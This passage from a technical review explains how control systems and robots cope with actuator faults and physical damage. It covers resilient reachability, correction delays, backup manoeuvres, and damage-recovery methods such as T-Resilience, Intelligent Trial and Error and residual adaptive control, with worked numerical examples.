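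Bouvier and Ornik explain why older methods don't fit such a fault well. Robust control needs the unwanted pushes to be much smaller than the controller's own. Adaptive control estimates quantities that change slowly, but a runaway thruster may change its output faster than the estimate can follow. Work on fault-tolerant control mostly covers actuators that have weakened or jammed.

They call a target resiliently reachable if the working actuators can bring the plant there in finite time, whatever the faulty ones do. The controller may use what the faulty actuators have done so far but not what they will do next. To find out what is possible, Bouvier and Ornik calculate the control left over after cancelling the worst faulty output:

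$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, z \in B\mathcal{U} \;:\; z - Cw \in B\mathcal{U} \ \text{ for every } w \in \mathcal{W} \,\}$$

$B\mathcal{U}$ contains every push that the working actuators can produce, and $Cw$ is the push from the faulty ones when their output is $w$. $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the net pushes that the controller can deliver whatever the faulty actuators do. Suppose three identical motors move a cart along a rail, each with a force of up to 1 in either direction. If one stops responding to the controller and pushes unpredictably, the other two can cancel it and still have a force of 1 left to move the cart. With only two motors, the working one can hold the cart still but can't move it.

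This kind of resilience needs many spare actuators. Bouvier reports that a plant that stays put when nothing pushes it, and whose commands have limited energy, needs at least $2n + 1$ actuators in $n$ dimensions to survive the loss of any one. That means three for the cart and seven for a vehicle that moves freely in space. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020) looks for designs that achieve this with as little redundancy as possible.

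Bouvier and Ornik prove that a linear plant with limited actuators can return to rest from every state only if none of its deviations grow exponentially when uncontrolled. Spare actuators don't remove this condition, which is why the leaning robot had a point of no return even before the fault. A plant that settles by itself can return to rest from any state, but it can't reach every distant target, because far from rest its tendency to return is stronger than its actuators. Most plants don't meet the conditions for reaching every target, so it matters in practice which ones remain reachable.

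Bouvier and Ornik calculated this for a model of a fighter jet flying at 2,000 metres. The jet can cancel a fault in any one of eight of its ten actuators, but not in either of the two that redirect the engine's thrust, because those two have a stronger effect than all the others combined. In one simulated accident, the jet loses control of a flap on its right wing, and the jolt sets it rolling at 0.44 radians (about 25 degrees) per second. A two-dimensional view of the calculation, showing only roll angle and roll rate, suggests that the jet could return to steady flight after 0.16 seconds at the earliest. At 0.5 radians per second, this view looks much the same, but the full nine-dimensional calculation doesn't find that the jet can reach steady flight within 0.2 seconds. The method deliberately underestimates what the jet can reach, so a pilot might still recover, but checking only roll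 angle and roll rate could give false confidence.

A system that eventually reaches its target may still get there too late. Bouvier points out that a drone could run out of battery on the way, or a spacecraft out of fuel. He and Ornik therefore compare the shortest possible times to reach the target before and after the fault, assuming the worst faulty behaviour. In a model of three heated offices, a worker who overrides the door and window controls in one room can raise the time to reach the target temperature from 42.5 to 110.5 seconds. If someone takes over the central heating and cooling, the rooms can take 4.7 times as long as normal. Such a delay is tolerable in an office but probably not for a robot that is falling over.

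### The cost of a late response

These calculations assume that the controller sees a faulty output and answers it instantly. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators*, drop this assumption. They define the minimal correction time $T_c$ as the shortest time, no less than the actuator's delay, after which the controller can counteract any faulty output. If there is no such time, some faulty outputs have effects that the controller can never cancel. If there is, and the plant is linear, the controller can return to its planned path to within a distance of

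$$\rho = \frac{c}{\mu}\left(e^{\mu T_c} - 1\right)$$

where $c$ is the largest faulty push and $\mu$ limits how fast the plant can amplify an error. This guarantee also requires enough spare control to correct any initial error.

For a plant that amplifies errors, the error bound grows exponentially with the correction time. With $c = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.2$ per second, the error is at most 0.11 for a correction time of 1 second and at most 3.2, about 29 times as much, for 10 seconds. Bouvier and colleagues note that feedback may do better in practice than the simple controller behind this bound. Even so, speeding up the sensors and actuators is likely to help such a plant more than choosing a better command after a long delay.

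Bouvier and colleagues' main example is a 600-kilogram spacecraft that circles a satellite to inspect it. The spacecraft has five thrusters and must stay at least 50 metres from the satellite. If it loses control of thruster 4, the others can cancel the unwanted thrust and still have over 800 times the control that the planned path requires. If it loses any of the other four, it may have no control left in at least one direction, and it can't follow the path. The thrusters all have the same maximum thrust, so the difference comes from where they point, which a designer who only counted spare thrusters would miss. In simulation, the controller followed the path accurately after the loss of thruster 4, despite the delay.

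### Easier tasks and backup manoeuvres

When the original task becomes impossible, the controller may still be able to do a different one. Before the fault, the actuator could hold the leaning plant steady at any lean below 5, for example to reach over an obstacle. After the fault, it can't hold a commanded lean of 2, but it can still hold 0.4 with 80% of full effort. The controller can keep the plant from falling only if it drops the old target in time.

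Bouvier and Ornik's method finds targets that a damaged system is guaranteed to still be able to reach, but it doesn't rank them. A delivery robot that can no longer climb stairs might leave the parcel at the bottom, return to the depot or wait for help. Someone has to decide beforehand which of these is acceptable, since the robot may have only a few seconds to choose.

Some backup plans work only if the system keeps them available until it needs them. Besides the robust landing controller, Kamath and colleagues developed two methods for hazards that the lander's models don't include, such as boulders missing from an old map. One calculates during the descent which states the lander can still reach from its current position, and therefore where it could divert. The other, called decision-deferral, keeps several landing sites within reach for as long as possible.

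Suppose two landing sites are 400 metres apart and the lander can move sideways 10 metres for every second left before touchdown. If it descends straight towards one site, it can't switch to the other in the last 40 seconds. If it stays midway between them, it is 200 metres from each and can wait until 20 seconds before touchdown to choose. During those extra 20 seconds its cameras get closer to the ground and may reveal which site is blocked. However, this path is longer and probably uses more fuel.

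This is a good way to prepare for unforeseen events, because Kamath and colleagues don't need to predict which hazard will block a site. They do need to supply the alternative sites and an accurate model of what the lander can do. If an engine is damaged unexpectedly, the calculated reachable set may be too large, and the lander could wait too long before choosing a site. It would first have to estimate its remaining thrust, which takes time, as a similar estimate did for the leaning robot.

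### When the first failure is final

Some systems cannot recover from their first failure. If every failure is final, $f = 1$ in the two-mode model, and the expected time to loss is $1/p$, which doesn't depend on the speed of repair. For the crashed lander and the robot that has fallen on someone, only prevention would have helped, even if the designers couldn't foresee every cause.

Supporters of resilience can reply that many final failures begin as recoverable ones, so designers can try to slow the fall. Suppose a heavier base reduces the natural growth of the robot's lean from 20% to 10% a step. The original rule then shrinks the lean by 2% a step even with the weakened actuator, so the robot doesn't need to find the fault. The heavier base was meant to give the robot time to recover, but it has made the controller robust to the fault.

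Designers can also keep reserves. If the leaning robot's command limit were 2 instead of 1, the recoverable set after the fault would double to $|x| < 1$. From a lean of 0.3, the controller could wait until step 15 instead of step 6. Similarly, Bouvier and colleagues find that, ignoring delay, the damaged spacecraft can return to its planned path sooner when that path requires less thrust. Reserves add expense and weight, and an owner may be tempted to use them for higher speed in normal operation, leaving none for an accident.

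The remaining option is to limit how many units fail together, which the warehouse owner did not do by running one controller on 200 robots. If each robot has a 1% chance of destroying itself this year, the expected loss is two robots whether the causes are independent or shared, but only a shared flaw creates a real chance of losing all 200 at once. Varied controllers and gradual rollouts reduce that chance. Zhu and Başar warn that connections between systems can magnify failures, so the owner also needs to keep one robot's failure from spreading.

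With these precautions, a fleet can recover from an event that destroys one of its robots. They work best when the machines are expendable. They do much less for the passengers of the first aircraft to crash, even if that crash makes every later aircraft safer.

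## Can a damaged robot find a new way to act?

A six-legged robot that loses a leg may be able to keep walking, but it has to find a way of walking on the other five that nobody prepared in advance. Since 2006, several groups have tested this by breaking, unplugging or removing parts of real robots. In some of their methods the robot first identifies what has broken, while in others it tries different movements until one works.

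### Inferring the body from its movements

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson began with diagnosis in 2006. Their robot had four legs, eight motors and roughly the shape of a starfish. Its computer kept about 15 rival self-models, which are simulations of the robot's own body that disagree about its structure. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, describe the procedure:

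1. The computer simulates each available action on every self-model and picks the action whose predicted effects differ most.
2. The robot performs that action and records how its body tilts.
3. An evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, revises the self-models to fit all the measurements so far.
4. After about 15 actions, the computer takes the most accurate self-model and searches for a way to walk in simulation.

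Suppose one self-model has a full-length right leg and another has a short one. Raising the left leg tilts both models equally, so that action doesn't help the robot choose between them. Pushing with the right leg tilts the first model by 10 degrees and the second by 2. If the real robot tilts by 3 degrees when it does this, its right leg is probably short.

When part of a leg came off, the robot repeated the procedure, starting from its old self-model, and found a new gait. The procedure took about fifteen actions, while methods that learn to walk directly on a robot often need hundreds of trials. But only half of the runs produced a correct self-model, according to Koos and colleagues. After the damage, the search kept the layout of the body and changed only the sizes of its limbs. The self-model could therefore represent a shortened leg but not a jammed motor, so the robot's designers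 had to some extent anticipated the kind of damage.

Koos and colleagues add that the robot may waste actions on details that don't matter for walking, and that a gait that works in simulation can still fail on the floor. They ran their own version of the method on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Each run took about 250 minutes, and none found a working gait. Because they were testing a rival's method on a more complicated robot than the original, this is only weak evidence against self-models in general, but it suggests that inferring a whole body becomes much harder as the body gains parts.

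### Keeping the movements that still match the simulator

Koos and colleagues instead proposed T-Resilience, in which the robot keeps its simulator of the intact body and learns which gaits the simulator still predicts correctly. For example, a gait that puts weight on a missing leg might cover 75 centimetres in simulation but only 10 on the floor, while a gait that holds that leg in the air might cover 45 in simulation and 42 on the floor. The second gait is the better choice, and the robot can find it without diagnosing which leg is missing.

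The algorithm starts with 100 random gaits and improves them in simulation over 1,000 rounds. Every 40 rounds, the robot performs one of them for three seconds and uses its own camera to estimate how far it travelled. A regression model then learns to use the pattern in which the feet touch the ground to predict the gap between simulated and real distance. The search favours gaits with a long simulated distance and a small predicted gap, and keeps the collection varied. At the end, it picks the fastest gait with a predicted gap under 10 centimetres.

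The whole process takes about 20 minutes, including about six for the 25 tests on the robot. Koos and colleagues ran it five times for each kind of damage. Before any damage, a standard hand-designed gait covered 78 centimetres in three seconds. After the robot lost a middle leg, that gait covered 15 centimetres, while the median gait from T-Resilience covered 65. Local search, which makes small changes to a gait and tests them on the robot, found gaits only about a third as fast as those from T-Resilience.

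The loss of a hind leg was much harder. The old gait made the robot fall over, and T-Resilience reached only 30 centimetres, which was not reliably better than local search. About half of the 25 tests tipped the robot over, and the algorithm ignored those, so it had few useful measurements to learn from. Koos and colleagues accept that the simulator of the intact robot was too inaccurate in this case and would have needed an update. This fits the condition Matthiesen and colleagues set for learning after an unforeseen event, that some relationships must survive it.

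T-Resilience also handled bad measurements well. Local search sometimes found gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance travelled, and it kept those gaits because they appeared fast. T-Resilience rejected them because the measured distance didn't match the simulated one. This check is useful for any repair method that has to measure its own success.

### Making a map before the accident

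T-Resilience does most of its computing while the damaged robot waits. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a method, Intelligent Trial and Error, that does this computing before deployment. It gives the robot a map of many different gaits, which the robot searches after an accident.

The map describes each gait by six numbers, one for the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. The computer rounds each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 15,625 possible types of gait. It then fills the map using a simulator of the intact robot:

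1. It simulates 400 random controllers and stores the fastest one of each type.
2. It picks a stored controller at random, changes some of its 36 parameters and simulates the result.
3. It stores the new controller if its type is still empty or if it is faster than the one already there.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has simulated 40 million controllers.

Building the map took two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced about 13,000 gaits. Each gait is compared only with others of its type, so the map keeps a slower gait that hardly uses the middle left leg. An ordinary search would have kept only the fastest gait and discarded this one, which may be the best available once that leg is gone.

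The robot starts searching the map when its performance drops by an amount that the user has set. It treats the simulated speeds as a prior, meaning an initial estimate to correct with evidence. It tests the most promising gait for five seconds, measures the speed, and corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones. The correction uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. After a single test, the new prediction for gait $x$ is

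$$\mu(x) = P(x) + \frac{k(x, \chi)}{1 + \sigma^2}\,\big(m - P(\chi)\big)$$

where $P$ is the speed according to the map, $\chi$ is the gait that the robot tested and $m$ is its measured speed. The noise term $\sigma^2$ is 0.001. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as they become more different. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, two gaits that differ by 0.25 in one leg's share of ground time have a similarity of about 0.75. If they differ by 1, it is about 0.06.

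Suppose the map contains only three gaits. Gait B differs from gait A by 0.25 in one leg, and gait C differs from A by 1 in another leg. The robot tests A first because A has the highest predicted speed, but it walks at only 0.10 metres per second.

| Gait | Map's prediction (m/s) | After testing A | After testing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

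A was 0.22 slower than predicted. B is similar to A, so its predicted speed falls by about 0.17, even though the robot hasn't tried B. C's predicted speed hardly changes.

To choose the next test, the algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each prediction, equal to 0.05 times the prediction's standard deviation. The totals are about 0.18 for B and 0.32 for C, so the robot tests C and measures 0.25. After one failure, the robot avoids a whole family of gaits, which is how it can search thousands of them in a few tests.

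The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest remaining prediction, or after 20 tests. After the first test, the robot had measured 0.10 and needed 0.24, so it continued. After the second, it had measured 0.25 and needed 0.225, so it stopped. This rule compares a gait with the rest of the map, not with the robot's speed before the damage. If every prediction in the map has fallen very low, the search can end with a very slow gait, so an owner still needs a separate threshold for acceptable performance.

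### What the damaged robots regained

Cully and colleagues ran the search 240 times on a physical six-legged robot with 18 motors. They tested the intact robot, four kinds of damage and a makeshift repair, with five runs for each of eight separately built maps in every condition. The table compares the median speeds with those from T-Resilience, converted to centimetres per second. The fixed gait is the hand-designed one in each experiment.

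| Condition | T-Resilience: fixed gait | T-Resilience: new gait | Intelligent Trial and Error: fixed gait | Intelligent Trial and Error: new gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 26 | 25 | 24 | 32 |
| One leg without power | 9 | 20 | 3 | 22 |
| One leg shortened by half | 8 | 15 | 4 | 24 |
| Middle leg missing | 5 | 22 | 4 | 21 |
| Hind leg missing | 0 | 10 | – | – |
| Two legs missing | 3 | 15 | 5 | 17 |

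With Intelligent Trial and Error, the damaged robot reached 53% to 75% of the speed that the same method found for the intact robot. After the loss of a middle leg, both methods produced about the same speed. The experiments used similar but not identical robots, so small differences in speed mean little. Intelligent Trial and Error improved more clearly on recovery time, with a median of eight tests and 66 seconds, compared with 25 tests and 20 minutes for the other method. Cully and colleagues describe recovery as taking less than two minutes, which is true of most runs, but the slowest 5% took more than 134 seconds.

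The map accounts for much of this. In simulation, a standard search over the 36 parameters without a map didn't find working gaits. The method also doesn't seem to depend on one particular way of describing gaits. Results were similar when Cully and colleagues described each gait by the robot's tilt or by six features picked at random from 63.

The fixed gait is an easy baseline to beat, however, because it moves the legs in two groups of three and so depends on all six. A gait designed for five legs, or a controller trained on robots with missing legs, would have been a harder test of whether searching after the accident is worthwhile. A robot that regains two thirds of its speed has recovered well, but a robust controller might have lost less speed.

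The algorithm also had no information about which part had broken, but the experimenters chose the damage. Cully and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot lost each leg in turn, and used them to set the distance over which one test affects other predictions. If this distance is too small, the search is slow, and if it is too large, the search can miss good gaits. They chose a good compromise for lost legs, which were then among the test cases. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a robot can recover without a diagnosis, but weaker evidence that it can recover from damage nobody involved had thought of.

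A failed test also didn't end the robot's search for a new gait. When damage made it flip over, the software recorded a distance of zero and went on to another gait. Still, Cully and colleagues compared variants of their method in simulation, partly because doing so on the real robot would have repeatedly worn it out or broken it. A robot on a laboratory floor can try eight gaits for five seconds each, whereas the fighter jet that lost control of a flap had a fraction of a second to respond and couldn't stop in the air between tests.

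### When the map has no answer

Cully and colleagues' second robot did not always recover from damage. It was an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers damaged it in 14 ways, mostly by jamming joints or giving them a permanent offset, and ran 15 trials for each. The gripper came within 5 centimetres of the centre of the bin in every trial for 12 of the 14 types of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of trials for the other two.

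The map did not contain the postures that would have worked in those two cases. It stored one posture for each gripper position, regardless of how the joints produced that position. An intact arm can sensibly reach a point by bending all its joints evenly, but a damaged arm may be able to reach the same point only with a very uneven bend, which there was no reason to keep in the map.

A designer therefore has to choose features that will still distinguish useful behaviours after the damage. If she expects a walking robot's legs to break, the time each leg spends on the ground is a natural choice. More detailed descriptions would help, but each added feature increases the computation needed to fill the map.

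### Learning without going back to the start

Many learning methods require someone to return the robot to the same position after each trial, which is impossible in a collapsed building. The robot also has to consider its surroundings while it learns. For example, if it is facing a wall, it should not try a gait that walks forwards next. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) presents a method designed for this situation.

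Their robot also carries a map made in simulation, but this map arranges about 1,500 actions by where each takes the robot in three seconds. After the damage, a Gaussian process corrects the predicted movement of each action, including how far it turns the body. An action that used to move the robot straight ahead may now make it veer right. A search for the fastest straight gait would reject that action, but a robot that can predict the turn can use it to get around an obstacle on the left.

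Before each action, a planner simulates many possible sequences of actions and heavily penalizes collisions. It accounts for the uncertainty of each prediction, so an action with an uncertain outcome scores worse near a wall than in the open. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence, measures where it ends up, corrects its predictions and plans again. This lets it learn while it travels, without anyone carrying it back to its starting point.

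In simulation, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues tested three kinds of damage on flat and rough ground. They measured how many actions the robot needed to reach each of 30 targets. If an intact robot needs 8 actions and a damaged one needs 10, the damaged robot has recovered 80% of its ability. By this measure, their robot recovered 52% to 80%, while one that planned without learning recovered 38% to 68%. A third method, which tried to learn without a map, reached none of the targets in about 600 actions.

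They then removed a middle leg from a physical robot and tested it in two arenas, with five runs in each. The learning robot needed a median of 13 actions per target in the first arena and 18 in the second, while planning without learning needed medians of 28 and 25. The difference was larger in the first arena than in the simulations, probably because the robot was also correcting ordinary errors in its simulator. These tests didn't include an intact robot, so they don't show how much of its ability the robot regained.

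Planning took up to a minute before each three-second action. Reaching a target less than 3 metres away could take over ten minutes, which is slow but acceptable if the alternative is to abandon the robot. An external camera system tracked the robot's position and the planner was given the location of every obstacle, information that a robot in a collapsed building would lack. The method also assumes that an action has the same effect wherever it starts, which is reasonable on fairly even ground but not for a robot lying on its back.

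### Recovering with a diagnosis

A robot that can identify its damage may not need trial and error. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, trained one neural network to identify the damage and another to walk despite it. The robot runs a simulation of its healthy body alongside its real movements, and the first network classifies the damage from the differences between the two over a fixed period. The walking policy receives the damage type as an extra input. Diagnosis takes one trial, but Verma and colleagues tested the method only on simulated robots.

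The first network always picks from a fixed list of damage types, which covers at most two damaged legs. If a leg comes half loose and drags along the ground, none of the options is correct, and the policy may walk as if the leg were missing. A search through a map could still find a gait that works. Trial and error is therefore safer for damage outside the list, though diagnosis is faster when the list includes the damage.

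Verma and colleagues object that methods using maps require a lot of computing, need repeated trials on the robot and cannot cope with unknown ground. The first two criticisms are fair. The third is too strong, because in tests by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, simulated robots reached their targets on rough ground with a map made for flat ground.

Farghdani and Chhabra (2025), in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, also avoid trials on the robot, but their reason is that a bad gait can damage it further. They tell the algorithm which legs are missing. If one leg is missing, a fixed rule makes the other five swing in three groups, one after another, so at least three feet are always on the ground. If two are missing, the other four swing one at a time. The algorithm then uses a simulator of the damaged body to adjust 14 numbers, including the positions of the feet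 and the length and height of each step.

This method restored walking on a physical six-legged robot within an hour. Intelligent Trial and Error takes about a minute, but the robot can fall over during that time. A fragile robot that has time would do better with the slower method, as long as it has a reliable way to tell which legs still work. The slower method also needs at least two working legs on each side. It treats a partly broken leg as missing and assumes the robot can lift that leg out of the way.

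### Repertoires learned on the real robot

The maps described so far come from simulators, so their quality depends on how well an engineer has modelled the robot. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents a method called URSA, in which a robot builds a varied repertoire of movements by practising in the real world. After damage, the robot searches that repertoire with Intelligent Trial and Error. In one run with a damaged leg, it recovered within eight trials, about as many as Cully's robot needed.

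URSA did better than DayDreamer, a rival learning method, in every case except the failure of the back right leg. In simulation, it also did better than another rival, DOMiNiC, after damage to an upper leg joint, but DOMiNiC did better when a whole leg failed. DOMiNiC requires every movement in its repertoire to perform nearly as well as the best one, whereas URSA puts more weight on variety. DOMiNiC's better result after the more severe damage is a little surprising, because the usual argument for a map is that severe damage calls for unusual movements, but evidently those movements help only if they also perform well.

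*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes robots that rely more on their bodies than on a search. They are made of modules that can each work alone. A single policy, trained on many examples of damage, controls whatever remains after an amputation, so the robot needs no trials after the accident. This design combines redundancy with robust training.

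### Gaits that don't last

A gait can look good for a few seconds and then make the robot drift, slow down or tip over. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) presents a method for predicting how a gait will perform over repeated use. Before deployment, a simulated six-legged robot repeats each of many gaits for about 12 seconds under different kinds of damage. After an accident, the robot tries gaits for 0.75 seconds at a time without returning to the start. It prefers gaits with good long-term predictions and ranks those with uncertain predictions lower.

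Kim compared this with a simpler search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error in 108 simulated tasks. In each task, a leg came off, lost its lower part or locked in place. Gaits were scored from 0 to 1 on a combination of speed, straightness, energy use and stability. Compared with the simpler search, the new method raised the final gait's score by 0.106 on average and cut the share of very poor final gaits by about 28 percentage points. The improvements over a robot that kept its old gait were smaller, at 0.086 and about 18 points.

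The simpler search did slightly worse on average than no search at all, and it ended with a very poor gait about 10 percentage points more often. This is a useful warning that searching can leave a robot worse off, and the robot has to carry out every trial itself. But the result isn't a fair test of Intelligent Trial and Error, because the search had only 24 gaits to choose from, all variations on the best gait for an intact robot, while Cully's robot had about 13,000 very different ones. Kim makes clear that the search was not a reproduction of the original method.

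The new method's predictions use information about the damage, which the simpler search did not receive. The new method's training data also included the same three kinds of damage, though on other legs. A robot in a yard may lack these advantages. Even with them, the method's scores remained low after a leg came off or lost its lower part, and Kim has not tested it on a physical robot.

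## Can a controller correct itself while it runs?

An aircraft or a running robot can't stop for trials, so its only data are the results of commands it has to give anyway. A controller can use those results to adjust its own parameters, learn a small correction on top of a frozen network, or estimate the current conditions.

### Adjusting parameters from the error

Classical adaptive control is the oldest of these methods. The engineer writes a control rule with a few adjustable parameters, and a second rule, the adaptive law, changes them at every step. It uses the tracking error, which is the gap between the movement the plant was supposed to make and the one it made. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, use a standard law of this kind, normalised least mean squares, as one of their baselines:

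$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \frac{e_t\, \phi_t}{\|\phi_t\|^2 + c}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $e_t$ for the error and $\phi_t$ for the signals that the parameters multiply, such as joint angles and speeds. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each change, and the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. The parameters whose signals were largest at the time of the error change most, because those signals probably contributed most to the error.

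In the leaning robot example, the lean grows by 20% a step without control, and a fault cuts the actuator to a tenth of its normal strength. Suppose the controller keeps an estimate $\hat b$ of that strength and sets $u = -1.2x/\hat b$, up to the limit of 1. If the estimate were right and the command stayed within its limit, the lean would disappear in one step. The error $e$ is the actual next lean minus the predicted one, and the law becomes $\hat b \leftarrow \hat b + \eta\, e/u$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no noise, the robot does the following:

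| Step after the fault | Lean | Estimated strength (true value 0.1) | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.55 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.21 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.16 | −1.00 |

The robot's lean never comes near 0.5, where recovery becomes impossible. At step 3 the estimate is still twice the true value, but the robot is already righting itself, so a rough estimate is enough here.

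With $\eta = 1$ the controller would find the right strength after one step, but it would also respond to gusts as if they were faults. Suppose a healthy robot leans by 0.05 and a gust holds it there for a step despite the correction. The law's estimate of the actuator's strength then falls by five sixths, so the next command is six times too strong and throws the robot to a lean of 0.3 on the other side.

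The law in this example works because the engineer knew that a fault would affect $b$, though not how far $b$ would fall. A neural network has thousands of parameters, none of which represents a motor's strength. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Control for Fast Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, add that classical methods often assume persistent excitation, meaning commands varied enough to reveal every parameter. When a robot stands almost still, its adaptive law gets very little information about those parameters.

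### A small correction on top of a frozen network

Residual adaptation leaves the network alone. The trained controller $\pi$ stays frozen, and a second, much simpler controller learns a correction $u_t$ while the robot runs. *Residual Control for Fast Recovery* gives the formula

$$a_t = \pi(s_t) + u_t, \qquad \|u_t\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the action that the motors receive. The correction is a weighted sum of many fixed features of the robot's recent movement. At each step the weights change in proportion to the tracking error times the features, much as in the classical law. Both papers by Jayasinghe and colleagues model this arrangement on the cerebellum, the part of the brain that refines movements without planning them.

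The bound $\varepsilon$ matters because the correction is untested and may be wrong, since the robot learned it seconds ago from a few movements. When the leaning robot is healthy, the original rule cancels the lean completely, so the next lean equals the correction. With a bound of 0.3, even the worst correction leaves the robot leaning by 0.3, which is far inside the healthy recoverable set.

Jayasinghe and colleagues put this in general terms. They assume that the frozen controller is input-to-state stable, which means that a bounded disturbance can push the robot only a bounded distance from its normal pattern of movement $\mathcal{M}$. The correction then counts as one more bounded disturbance:

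$$\text{dist}(s_t, \mathcal{M}) \le \beta\big(\text{dist}(s_0, \mathcal{M}),\, t\big) + \alpha\Big(\max_{k \le t} \|u_k\|\Big)$$

The first term describes the starting error and fades with time. The second grows with the largest correction so far, so keeping corrections small limits the harm.

The bound $\varepsilon$ also limits how much the correction can help. With the weakened actuator, the original rule and a full correction together give a next lean of $1.08x - 0.1\varepsilon$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x < 1.25\varepsilon$. With a bound of 0.3, the robot recovers from any lean below 0.375, but with a bound of 0.2 it recovers only from leans below 0.25, so a robot at 0.3 falls over. The engineer has to pick the bound before she knows what the fault will be.

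The guarantee also assumes that the frozen controller still stabilises the plant after the change, which the original rule doesn't do with the actuator at a tenth of its strength. Where the guarantee holds, the controller was already robust enough to keep the robot's state within bounds, so the correction can improve only its performance. There is no guarantee that the correction will stop a robot from falling when it otherwise would, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

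Jayasinghe and colleagues add a gate that weakens any correction pointing against the frozen controller's command. This is sensible if a motor has become weaker, because the right correction then points the same way as the command. But if a fault has reversed the motor, the right correction points the other way, and the gate will weaken it.

### Estimating the conditions from recent movement

A controller can also learn many versions of its job in advance and work out during operation which one applies. One network estimates the present conditions $\hat z_t$ from the last $K$ states and actions, and the controller takes that estimate as an extra input:

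$$\hat z_t = g(s_{t-K}, a_{t-K}, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t, \hat z_t)$$

The best-known example is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik published in 2021 for four-legged robots. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) describes its two training stages. First, the controller learns with privileged information about its surroundings, which is available only in simulation. Then a second network learns to estimate that information from the robot's recent joint movements. If a leg moves less than usual for a given command, the load may be heavier or the motor weaker. The network may not need to distinguish between these causes if the same response works for both.

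Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology (2022), combines this idea with a classical adaptive law. A network trained on flights in different winds learns a small set of force patterns that many winds have in common. In flight, the law adjusts only how much of each pattern is present:

$$\text{wind force} \approx \sum_i a_i\, \phi_i(x)$$

The network supplies the patterns $\phi_i$ and stays frozen, while the drone adjusts the coefficients $a_i$. Estimating these few numbers takes much less data than retraining the network.

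Rapid Motor Adaptation keeps its control rule fixed during operation because both of its networks are frozen, and only the estimate that passes between them changes. It is a robust controller with a memory, and its uncertainty set is the range of conditions it was trained on. Within that range, it can respond quickly because it has nothing new to learn. Outside the range, the estimate may describe the nearest training condition, and the controller will respond to that condition instead of the actual one.

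A robot can measure some conditions with sensors instead of estimating them. Sagar and Senanayake use the temperature, current and voltage readings that most servo motors already report. Their method, TeAR, rescales and shifts each command of a frozen controller by a bounded amount, and leaves the command unchanged when all readings are normal. They trained it on assumed curves that link each reading to lost motor capacity. In a test where the true losses followed different curves, the frozen controller succeeded in 25.6% of attempts and TeAR in 31.8%. Dividing each command by the assumed loss achieved 30.6%, so most of the gain came from having a rough idea of the loss rather than from the learned network. On a physical arm with hot motors, TeAR improved success by 10 to 15%. Such sensors are very useful for faults they can measure, but a temperature sensor can't detect that a gripper is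 missing.

### Faults that begin after training

In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control*, Jayasinghe and colleagues tested a residual controller on the standard simulated robots HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner), Ant (which has four legs) and Humanoid. They trained each frozen controller on a healthy robot and introduced faults only afterwards, without giving the controller any information about them. The faults included motors at 40% to 90% of their normal strength, constant offsets in the commands, bodies 1.2 to 1.6 times as heavy, joints with up to 2.2 times the normal damping, and friction between 0.1 and 2 times normal.

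One residual controller compares the robot's movement with a recording of the same robot when healthy. It matches the two by phase of the stride, so the comparison still works when the robot has slowed down. The correction grows only after the average reward has stayed low for a while. On HalfCheetah, it cannot exceed 0.15 for any joint, where a full command is 1.

The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs with moderately weakened motors.

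| Controller | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, trained without faults | 3,612 | 4,542 | 8,168 |
| Frozen, trained with random faults | 3,093 | 5,278 | 11,620 |
| Estimates the fault from recent history | 7,548 | 3,128 | 5,754 |
| Simple online correction (least mean squares) | 4,000 | 4,273 | 8,703 |
| Residual controller | 7,239 | 5,622 | 13,981 |

The residual controller doubled the reward on HalfCheetah with only a small correction. It also came first or second on every robot when the joints were stiffer or friction was higher. The simple online correction, which uses the classical law with a similar limit but lacks the extra features and reward monitoring, achieved much less.

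The controller that estimates the fault had the advantage of training on the same kinds and severities of fault as the test. It scored best on HalfCheetah but did worse than the controller without adaptation on the other two robots. However, it uses a separately trained network, which may have learned to walk less well. The table gives no scores for healthy robots, so it is hard to tell whether this happened or how much of its normal performance any robot regained.

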